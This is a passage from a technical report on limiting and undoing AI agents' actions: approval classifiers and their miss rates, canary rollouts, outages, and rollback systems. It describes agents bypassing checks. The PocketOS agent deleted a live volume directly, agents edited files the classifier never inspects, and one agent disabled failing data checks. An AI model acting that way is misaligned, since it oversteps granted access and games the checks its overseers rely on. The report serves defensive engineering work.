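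Human approval is therefore more useful when companies ask for it rarely and say what the action will do. A reviewer at PocketOS would have learned little from the volume's ID, but would have found it hard to approve "delete the disk that holds the live bookings" without thinking.

### Approval by a classifier

If people can't review every action carefully, software can pick out the few that need attention. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans in August 2026, lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Most other actions, including terminal commands, go to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it because they might be persuasive but wrong, and the contents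 of files and web pages because they might include an attacker's instructions.

The classifier has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but would have blocked 85 of every 1,000 ordinary ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked only four of every 1,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in return for far fewer interruptions. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

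In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a set of changes, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. When the classifier does block an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

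Codex uses a reviewer only for requests to leave the sandbox, and the usual file and network limits stay in place, according to the documentation for OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of reviewer to provide firm guarantees.

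*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports much worse results from an independent test of auto mode. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some of the jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Unsafe actions got through partly because the agent often edited a file listing the jobs or stored objects instead of running a command, and the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check.

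| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | One clearly dangerous command per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | The same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Real actions by agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Codex reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Invented dangerous cases, real everyday requests | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of reviewed requests |

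The classifier works well when a command is plainly dangerous but poorly when the danger depends on which of several similar objects the user meant. Anthropic has changed auto mode since Ji and colleagues tested it in April 2026, so the current version may do better. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Judging a command by its effects

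The text of a command may not reveal what it does. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but the instructions are in a project file called a Makefile, so the same command may delete only temporary files in one folder and the source code as well in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection. Caper records which files changed and gives a short report to a language model, which accepts the result or restores the earlier state.

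Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Claude Code caused harm in 62.7% of the tasks with its own classifier and in 6.9% when Caper replaced the classifier and the models stayed the same. The report also reduced false alarms. In Wu and colleagues' own test program, the approving model blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks without the report and 1.0% with it.

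This works for files that the system can copy and restore. It can't safely test the deletion of a volume at a hosting company, because the request would either fail without a network connection or actually delete the volume. At most, the report would show that the agent had tried to contact the company. For live systems, the permissions on the credential therefore matter more than the quality of the reviewer.

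### The costs of narrow access

Restrictions also prevent useful work, which a company will miss if it counts only the accidents it has prevented. In another test by Wu and colleagues, on 682 development tasks, Caper cut the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. But the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask.

People who lose time to refusals tend to widen the permissions and have little reason to narrow them later. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some terminal commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files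 or contact any service. Auto mode, while on, ignores rules this broad.

An agent that works under its operator's role inherits any mistakes in that role's permissions, which may be years old. An engineer may have kept access from an earlier job and never used it, so it does no harm until an agent tries it, as Kiro apparently did. Agents can also give others too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, but the classifier blocked it.

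Salomon and colleagues suggest recording each excess permission with a named owner and a review date. After narrowing a permission, the engineer should attempt the forbidden action from every affected agent's account and confirm that the system blocks it.

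## Staged rollout and automatic health checks

Narrow permissions help little when an agent's job is to change a live system. An agent that updates an online shop's settings needs a credential that can update them. If it enters a bad value, the damage depends on how many customers the value reaches before the company notices. In a staged rollout, the company applies a change to a small part of the system first and extends it only while health measurements stay normal. These checks work the same way whether an engineer, an agent or an automated update made the change.

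### From test tier to rollback

At Meta, which owns Facebook, every code and configuration change has to pass automatic checks on its way to the live services. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe the program that runs them, the Service Health Checker. A release goes roughly like this:

1. The deployment pipeline installs the change in a test tier, a copy of the service that handles duplicates of real requests. The copy is a cheap place to find obvious faults, but it can't match the scale, the mix of hardware or the load of the real service.
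2. The pipeline installs the change on a canary, which may be 1% of the live servers or a small region.
3. The change runs there for a set waiting time, which engineers call bake time.
4. A query collects measurements, such as the share of requests that fail, from the changed servers and from a control group of comparable servers without the change.
5. The checker compares the measurements with a threshold and returns a verdict of pass or fail.
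6. After a pass, the pipeline moves on to a larger group of servers, and the waiting and checking start again. After a fail, most pipelines restore the previous version, while some pause and call an engineer.

Simple services may skip the test tier to save time, and complex ones may have several tiers with many phases in each. The pipeline fills in the list of servers each time it runs a query, so the owner of a service can write one query that works in every phase. The list also reduces the work of a rollback, because the pipeline uses it to restore only the servers that have the change.

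A fixed threshold might require that fewer than 1% of requests fail and that processors stay below 90% of their capacity. It catches large failures but doesn't adjust for traffic that rises and falls over the day and week. KL and colleagues find comparison with the control group more useful, because a busy Monday morning affects both groups alike. An owner can also let a few measurements fall outside the limits without failing the release, and can decide what happens if no measurements arrive. That last choice matters because a crashed server may report no failed requests.

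Each new service starts with standard checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors. Most owners never changed these defaults, so they became the most common checks at the company. Improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

A change can also harm a service its author has never heard of, as happened to the many programs that depended on DynamoDB in October 2025. Meta's engineers search past data for services whose measurements tend to move together, and the checker also runs the checks for those related services.

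### How long a canary needs

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a minute and sends 1% of them to the canary. Normally 0.1% of requests fail, so the canary produces about 10 errors a minute. This count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), so 7 or 13 errors in one minute would be unremarkable.

If a faulty change raises the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, the canary produces about 30 errors a minute. That is more than six standard deviations above normal, so a check would almost always detect it within a minute. In that minute the fault would cause about 20 extra errors, compared with 2,000 if the change were on all the servers.

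A subtler fault that adds 0.02 points causes only two extra errors a minute in the canary, too few to distinguish from chance at first. But the extra errors add up faster than the noise. After t minutes there are 2t extra errors, while the standard deviation of the normal count is √(10t). The excess reaches three standard deviations when 2t = 3√(10t), which happens after about 22 minutes.

| Fault adds to the error rate | Extra errors a minute in the canary | Time to reach three standard deviations | Extra errors a minute on all servers |
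|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 20 | under a minute | 2,000 |
| 0.03 points | 3 | 10 minutes | 300 |
| 0.02 points | 2 | about 22 minutes | 200 |
| 0.01 points | 1 | 90 minutes | 100 |

Halving the size of a fault quadruples the time needed to detect it. The times in the table assume that engineers know the normal error rate exactly. If they estimate it from a control group the same size as the canary, chance affects both groups, and the 22-minute detection time rises to 45 minutes. A much larger control group avoids most of the added delay.

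A smaller canary does not always reduce harm. With 0.1% of the traffic, the fault that adds 0.02 percentage points to the error rate would take almost four hours to detect and cause about 45 extra errors in that time, the same number as in the larger canary. Small canaries are useful because they limit the damage from severe faults before the system can react. If measurements arrive once a minute, a change that breaks every request will have broken 10,000 requests in a 1% canary by the first measurement, compared with a million on the full service.

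### False alarms

A check that counts errors every minute for half an hour has 30 chances to fail a good change. In the example, a healthy canary produces 20 or more errors, just over three standard deviations above normal, in about one minute out of 290. About 10% of good changes would therefore fail at least once during the half hour.

False alarms were a bigger problem at Meta than this arithmetic might suggest. KL and colleagues write that engineers stopped investigating checks that fired often, and that each false alarm held up the releases behind it. Checks also went out of date as the services they protected changed from day to day.

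Meta responded by measuring how accurate its health checks were. Every day, a program compares the checks' results with what happened afterwards, such as whether engineers tried the same change again after a rollback, and labels each alarm as true or false. Before changing a check, its owner can test the new version on 30 days of past measurements, which include known incidents. Over one year, the false-positive rate across the company fell from 12.1% to 2.7%.

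KL and colleagues never state what the 2.7% false-positive rate is a percentage of. It is probably the share of failed verdicts that were false alarms, because two senior engineers tested the figure by classifying 500 random failures. They found that the automatic labels understated it by 0.5%. In statistics, however, a false-positive rate is normally the share of healthy cases that fail the test, and the two can be very different. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty and the checks catch 90 of them. There would be two or three false alarms if the rate is a share of failed verdicts, but about 267 if it is a share of healthy changes.

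On either definition, the rate doesn't count faulty changes that passed, so a company could reduce its false alarms to zero by switching off the checks. Meta estimates the share of real faults that each check catches, but KL and colleagues publish no overall figure, writing only that the system prevents "a significant number" of serious incidents a year. The improvement is therefore good evidence that engineers have fewer pointless interruptions, but weaker evidence that fewer bad changes reach users.

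### Cloudflare's staged configuration

Cloudflare already released software in stages, first to its employees and then to growing shares of customers. Code Orange, the programme it finished in 2026, extended staged release to configuration, though customers can still change their own firewall rules almost instantly.

A staged rollout would probably have made the December 2025 outage minor. If engineers had first switched off the testing tool for 1% of traffic, with the same mix of customers, about 0.28% of all traffic would have failed instead of 28%. The 28% error rate within that 1% would also have been easy to detect.

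If the canary had included no customers on the older proxy, it would have looked healthy, and the pipeline would have sent the change to everyone. A random sample of servers will usually include the common combinations of software, hardware and settings, but it can easily miss the rare ones.

Cloudflare believes the finished work would have prevented both of its late-2025 outages. This is plausible, since both faults were severe and had immediate effects, but the company made that judgement about faults it already understood. Any staged rollout will have more difficulty catching faults that cause no noticeable problems until after the last stage.

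### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

Many Microsoft 365 services, including the email service Exchange Online, receive their traffic through shared gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a Windows fix made specifically for these servers. It ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reproduces the company's preliminary report. But the fix contained a defect that could make a server freeze under heavy load.

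Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna attributed the seizures to lock contention, according to Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A lock lets only one part of a program use certain shared data at a time, while the others wait. Waiting tends to get worse on machines with many processor cores because more work runs at once. The defect most affected newer servers with more cores, but Microsoft's test lab machines had fewer cores and handled different traffic.

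Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from Teams (the company's chat and meeting service) had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated fault the day before. With 14% of the servers gone, each remaining server must carry about 16% more traffic.

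The failure began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November. When a server stopped responding, an automatic system sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) adds that the extra load came from this rerouting, not from a rise in total traffic. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one region did not work either.

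Microsoft's usual rollback tools didn't help because the faulty change was months old. Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC the next day, 15 hours after the disruption began. They had to bring servers back in batches because the waiting traffic overwhelmed any server restarted alone. They also used a canary for the repair. In a status message quoted in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), the company described restarting a portion of its servers and returning traffic to them before doing the same more widely. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026).

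The fix could have correctly passed every health check in July, because the servers were healthy then. The root cause was already in place, but the trigger didn't come until November. Similarly, Google released new quota code region by region in 2025, and the faulty part didn't run in any region during the rollout. In both cases, a longer wait would have helped only if the triggering conditions had occurred during it.

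Engineers can create some of those conditions on purpose. They can test a fix in July at the load expected in November by sending extra traffic to a few changed servers until those servers approach their limit. KL and colleagues mention that Meta uses such live traffic tests alongside its health checker. The test has to include the newest hardware and a realistic mix of requests, both of which Microsoft's lab lacked.

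Engineers could also have monitored the move of Teams traffic. Microsoft made the move at roughly 8 p.m. on the American east coast, about 15 hours before the outage, so the first busy period came the next morning. A check that finished overnight would have found nothing. If Microsoft had moved a small part of the traffic and waited through a full working day, it might have seen a few servers fail, though perhaps only if capacity was already reduced.

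### Security patches that cannot wait long

Delaying a change that closes a security hole leaves systems vulnerable for longer. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. KL and colleagues cite this as a case of inadequate checks during deployment. AI has since increased the pressure to release fixes quickly, because it finds flaws faster than engineers can repair them.

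In mid-November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency all had outages within days of each other. On 17 November, Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) that he saw no sign of a cyberattack. He suggested that organisations were installing many security fixes quickly, sometimes simultaneously, on systems that could not cope with such rapid change. He called this assessment preliminary. IANS noted in *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) that he named no affected system or common cause.

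Forlini reported in *A failure of implementation* (2026) that a spokesperson for Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress much the same. One of the Sun's sources, an unnamed congressional official, described organisations trying to push through more patches at once than their systems were designed for, according to Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026).

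Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the newspaper's claim misleading. The claim rested on three anonymous sources and contradicted official explanations from the NSA, JPMorgan and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had its own outage that month. The NSA said that its service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance. But maintenance often includes installing patches, so the NSA's explanation may conflict less with the newspaper's than it appears to.

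A named source has since given this explanation. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on security patching in response to AI. His bank had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Moynihan is in a good position to know what happened at his own bank, but his remark is not a technical report, and JPMorgan gave a different explanation.

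So hurried patches probably caused some of the banks' trouble and may have caused the NSA's. It is unclear which patches broke which systems, or whether anyone had tried them on a canary first. Hurried patching is a poor explanation for Microsoft's outage, because the faulty fix had been in place since July.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test updates fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws. He expects the number of fixes to fall once organisations have dealt with the backlog. He compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

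That may justify shortening the tests, but rarely skipping them. In the earlier example, ten minutes on a 1% canary can reveal any fault that adds 0.03 points or more to the error rate. If a flaw has been in the software for years, another ten minutes of exposure adds little risk unless attackers are already using it. A short canary would still miss a fault that appears only in the bank's overnight processing or on the busiest day of the month.

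### Which of an agent's actions can go in stages

An agent's change can go through the same pipeline as an engineer's if the company can apply it to only a few servers or users, any harm would show up in something the health check measures, and the previous version remains available.

| Agent's action | Can the company try it on a small part first? | Harm that a health check could miss |
|---|---|---|
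| Change a setting or route | Yes, if servers or regions can hold different values | Faults that appear only at peak load |
| Release new code | Yes | Faults in code that the canary does not run |
| Grant a permission | Partly, one account at a time | Excess access, which causes no errors until someone uses it |
| Email customers | Yes, but the first recipients keep the message | Wrong prices in a message that arrives normally |
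| Delete a database | No | Loss of data that nobody needs until later |

An agent could delete 1% of a database's records first and watch for errors, but those records would already be gone. Half an hour without errors would show only that no program had needed them in that time, and a company may need its tax records only once a year.

The engineer or agent can still do part of a deletion in stages, by first blocking access to the database and leaving the data in place. If programs start to fail, restoring access ends the outage. If nothing fails for a few weeks, deleting the data is much safer. At PocketOS, blocking access to the volume would probably have revealed within minutes that it held the rental companies' live bookings.

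Many of the side effects described earlier would pass a health check. The database that cost $375 a month worked, and an emptied source file or an overly broad role doesn't raise a website's error rate. A company can add checks on spending, deleted records and new permissions, but somebody has to think of each harm beforehand. Staged rollout is much better at catching a change that makes a service slow, wrong or unavailable soon after it is deployed.

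An agent can also bypass the stages. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a canary in PocketOS's own release pipeline would have made no difference. An agent's credential therefore has to let it submit changes to the pipeline but not change the live service directly.

The health checks need the same protection. At Meta, they are configuration that a service's owner can edit. An agent told to get a release through might loosen a check's threshold, much as an agent in one of the GitHub complaints disabled failing data checks. People should therefore keep control of the thresholds for any service that agents can change.

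### Many agents in one canary

The effects of a change are easiest to judge when it is the only one in the canary. If each change spends 30 minutes there, a company making 1,000 changes a week has about three in the canary at any moment. If agents raise the volume to 10,000 changes a week, there will be about 30.

If the error rate then jumps, the check can show that something in the group of 30 is bad but not which change, because it only compares changed servers with unchanged ones. Rolling back all 30 probably removes 29 good changes, one of which may be a security patch. Engineers can find the bad change by testing half of the group, then half of whichever half contains it, and so on. With up to five rounds of 30 minutes each, the search could last two and a half hours, during which another 150 changes would arrive.

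Giving each of 30 changes its own 1% canary would expose 30% of the servers to untested changes and leave fewer unchanged servers for comparison. If the company instead divided a single 1% canary into 30 parts, the fault that adds 0.02 points would take about 11 hours to show, up from 22 minutes.

In a better method, taken from the design of experiments, the pipeline gives each server in the canary a random half of the changes, so each change is on about half of the servers. A program can then compare the servers with and without each change, and the effects of the other 29 changes roughly cancel out. The fault that adds 0.02 points would take about 90 minutes to find this way, but the company could test all 30 changes in that time. This method suits settings that engineers can switch on and off separately. It is much less practical for new versions of a program, which usually package many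 changes together.

Random assignment also works poorly when changes are harmless alone but harmful together. Thirty changes form 435 pairs, and each pair occurs on only about a quarter of the canary's servers. Microsoft's outage involved such a combination, since neither the July fix nor the move of Teams traffic had caused visible trouble on its own.

False alarms also increase with the number of changes. If a check wrongly fails 1% of healthy changes, a company making 10,000 changes a week gets about 100 false alarms a week. KL and colleagues found that stopped releases leave more servers in a partly updated state, which makes the next comparison harder. If agents change a service every day, its thresholds may also become outdated sooner.

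Some companies may therefore have to slow their agents down. A company that tests every change alone for 30 minutes in a single canary can test only 336 changes a week. It could reserve the canary for changes to its most important services and let agents work faster where an outage would matter less.

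## Undoing an agent's actions

When a bad change gets past the permissions and health checks, somebody has to undo it. An engineer can restore files and running programs from a saved copy. If a workflow stops halfway, a program can reverse the finished steps one at a time. Once the change has affected customers, banks or other outsiders, the company can only repair the damage with a further action, such as a refund.

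### One task, five actions

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to set up a paid membership. The agent edits a settings file, replaces the column of old loyalty points in the customer database with a membership column, emails 2,000 customers, charges one customer's card $50 and deletes a storage volume that looks unused. The shop's manager then says the membership should not start until next year.

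| Action | What restores the earlier state | What only compensates | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | A copy saved before the edit | Not needed if there is a copy | Colleagues' later edits, if the whole file goes back |
| Replace a database column | A saved copy of the old column | Estimating the points from past orders | Membership data entered since the change |
| Email customers | Nothing | A correction | The secrecy of the plan, and some customers' trust |
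| Charge a card | Nothing | A refund | The customer's use of the money in the meantime, and any fees |
| Delete a volume | A delayed deletion or a separate backup | Rebuilding records from emails and payments | Data written since the last backup, and time offline |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, whoever is undoing the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The file edit can meet all three conditions, but the email fails the third as soon as it reaches a customer. PocketOS failed the second because its hosting company held the only recent copies.

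Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five levels: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. In their draft labels, 115 of the 203 tools that change something (57%) are irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 tools with an AI's help, he agreed with the draft label for 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could reverse it.

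### Snapshots and later work

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. To restore the system, a tool compares the current files with the copy, puts back any that have changed or disappeared, and removes new ones. Some tools also save a running program's memory so that the program can continue from the same point.

This works well if nobody else has changed anything in the meantime. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and a second person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the second person's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. If both had edited the same line, the merge program left the file alone so that a person could decide.

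This loss can go unnoticed in a database. In another test, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo command removed the table along with the row. The database then matched its starting state, so a check that only compared the two would have reported success. In git, a command meant to remove the agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they don't show how often such losses happen.

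At the shop, restoring the whole database from a snapshot two hours after the agent's change would erase two hours of orders. Copying only the loyalty points from the snapshot, matched by customer number, would keep those orders.

### AgentRewind

Restoring the files leaves the agent's context unchanged, so it may still describe edits that no longer exist. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the agent's context and the outside world as separate states with different rules for rollback. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores the context and the project folder together:

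1. Each time the model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves the context and a snapshot of the folder.
2. If the agent gets stuck, it can ask for a list of earlier points and choose one.
3. The agent writes a short note about what went wrong.
4. AgentRewind restores the files and the context to the chosen point and adds the note.
5. The agent continues from there.

Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with three other strategies on 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. After every submission, an automatic checker described the first requirement the agent had failed to meet.

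| Strategy after a failed submission | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a second model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why going back partway can be better than starting again. The agent had to repair a software library and keep six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote those files. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting again restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the mistake, which preserved both the original test files and the repairs.

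Restoring only half of the state was much less effective. With GPT-5.4, the success rate fell to 65.9% when the system restored only the files and to 43.9% when it restored only the context. Restoring only the context was worse than simply continuing, probably because the agent's memory no longer matched the files on disk. Leaving out the note reduced success to 51.2%.

The checker helped the agents a lot by reporting when they had failed and roughly why. The PocketOS agent had no such checker. The gain was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of terminal tasks, where agents completed 83.1% of tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% by continuing without it. AgentRewind restores only the project folder, so in the shop example it would recover only the settings file.

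### Sagas and compensating actions

Database engineers dealt with half-finished work long before there were coding agents. A database normally treats a group of changes as a transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. A long transaction can delay many shorter ones by holding data they need. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of smaller ones, which they called a saga. Other work can run between the steps. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the steps already done.

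In the shop's membership saga, each step has its own compensating action:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Create a membership record | Mark the record as cancelled |
| Charge the card $50 | Refund $50 |
| Send a welcome email | Send a correction |

If the charge fails, the program cancels the membership record and stops. If a step after the charge fails, the program works backwards, refunding the $50 and then canceling the record.

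The order of the steps matters. If the program sent the welcome email before charging the card and the card was then declined, the customer would be welcomed to a membership they didn't have. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, recommends making an irreversible step either the point of no return or a step the program can safely retry. Here that means sending the email last and retrying if the mail server is down.

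Compensation rarely puts everything back. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns gives two examples: reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers in the records, and a company that has mailed a wrong letter can only phone the customer and ask them to ignore it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* adds that the compensation logic is specific to each application, so the shop can't buy a general undo program to cancel its memberships.

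The compensating action can also fail. Microsoft therefore advises making each one idempotent, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. This is true of "set the membership to cancelled" but not of "add $50 to the customer's balance." As arc42 points out, a compensating action can also run too early. For example, a program may give up waiting for a charge and issue a refund before the charge goes through.

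Sagas suit an agent that works through a fixed procedure, but they are harder to apply when the agent improvises with terminal commands, because nobody has written compensating actions for unexpected commands. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it.

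### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied transactions to agents that repair cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it and a fourth undoes failed repairs. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system and a severity score, which is a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
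2. It runs its commands in order. No other agent may change the system during this time.
3. It calculates the score again and keeps the changes if the score is no higher than before.
4. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

Suppose the severity score is 15 and a repair raises it to 30. STRATUS undoes the repair, and the score returns to 15. If another repair raises the score to 22 and then lowers it to 11, STRATUS keeps that repair. Every transaction therefore ends with a score no higher than it started with, so a series of failed repairs can't steadily raise the score.

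This guarantee assumes that undo works perfectly. STRATUS tries to ensure this by blocking commands it cannot undo and by moving files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRATUS's rules may miss some destructive commands and that perfect undo is still difficult for application data and for effects on outside services.

Using the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures. The best of the other agents solved six. STRATUS solved only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could try again but not undo the failed attempt first. Undo therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over a single attempt, though with 13 problems a single result changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points.

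STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, where the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. But in eight of these problems, STRATUS relied on the artificial fault disappearing when the affected program restarted. A real misconfiguration would usually remain after a restart.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from a more varied set of 90 problems. Repair rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5% across combinations of agent and model, with the highest rate achieved by STRATUS using a newer model. Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's ability to undo and retry. Several of them also helped build STRATUS, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

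Like a health check, the severity score covers only what the company monitors. If a repair deleted old tax records, the score might even improve, because the disk would have more free space.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can cause a new error. Suppose a shop's agent charges a card $50, crashes while saving the receipt, and restarts from a checkpoint made just before the charge. The bank still has the payment, but the restored agent has no record of it, so it charges the card again.

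Banks' standard protection against repeated requests is a unique reference that the program attaches to each payment. If the same reference arrives twice, the bank carries out only one payment. This works for an ordinary program that saves the reference and resends an identical request. A language model writes the request again when it retries, and may give it a different reference. The bank would then treat the two requests as separate payments and charge the customer twice.

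In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The sample is small and covers only one model, but the cause is clear. Zheng and colleagues also examined 12 popular tools for building or running agents and found none that ensures an outside action happens exactly once.

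ACRFence, a proposed remedy, places a program between the agent and its tools to keep an effect log of every irreversible action and the response to it. The log stays outside the checkpoint, so restoring the agent doesn't erase it. When the restored agent makes a request, a second language model compares it with the log. If only the payment reference or the time has changed, ACRFence returns the saved response without paying again. If the amount or the recipient is different, it blocks the request, shows the agent the earlier payment and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work.

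Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence yet, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. If it mistook a customer's second purchase for a repeat, the shop would hand over goods without payment.

For a known workflow, the shop could more simply have its payment program create the reference from the order number instead of letting the agent choose one. Order 1042 would then have the same reference before and after a restore. This wouldn't help with actions for which nobody had planned a reference, and the agent could still create a duplicate order.

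### Working out recovery before acting

Another approach is to look for a way to reverse an action before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in customer service. A person first lists which tool reverses each action, under what conditions and at what cost. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR reads the current records and searches the list for a sequence of reversing steps. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. It blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

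Suppose the person is 90% confident that a refund reverses a charge and counts the lost fees as a 10% loss. The refund scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, which is just enough. If the plan also includes an email that nobody can recall, that step scores 0, and so does the whole plan. Scoring the plan by its lowest-scoring step makes sense because even a perfect backup of the settings file can't be used to recall the email.

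Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and task type. POLAR raised the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on the retail tasks. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are a normal part of a shop's work, because they had effects outside the system.

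It is also unclear whether looking for a way to reverse each change caused the improvement. In a separate airline test with one model, the full version of POLAR raised the score by 0.080, while a version that recognised no way to reverse any change, and so blocked almost all of them, raised it by 0.087. The weaker models may have benefited just from making fewer changes. The task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

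Waghmare and Sufi hoped their five levels would reduce the number of approval requests, but they did not. Applied to records of 1,209 ordinary runs, with an extra check on actions that might send data outside, the levels would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Knowing what can be undone may still improve the decisions.

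### Delayed deletion, separate backups and restore drills

Some of the most useful protections are much simpler. For example, a storage provider can build the two-stage deletion described earlier into its delete command, so that deleted data stay recoverable for a set number of days. The agent's credential should not allow it to shorten that period.

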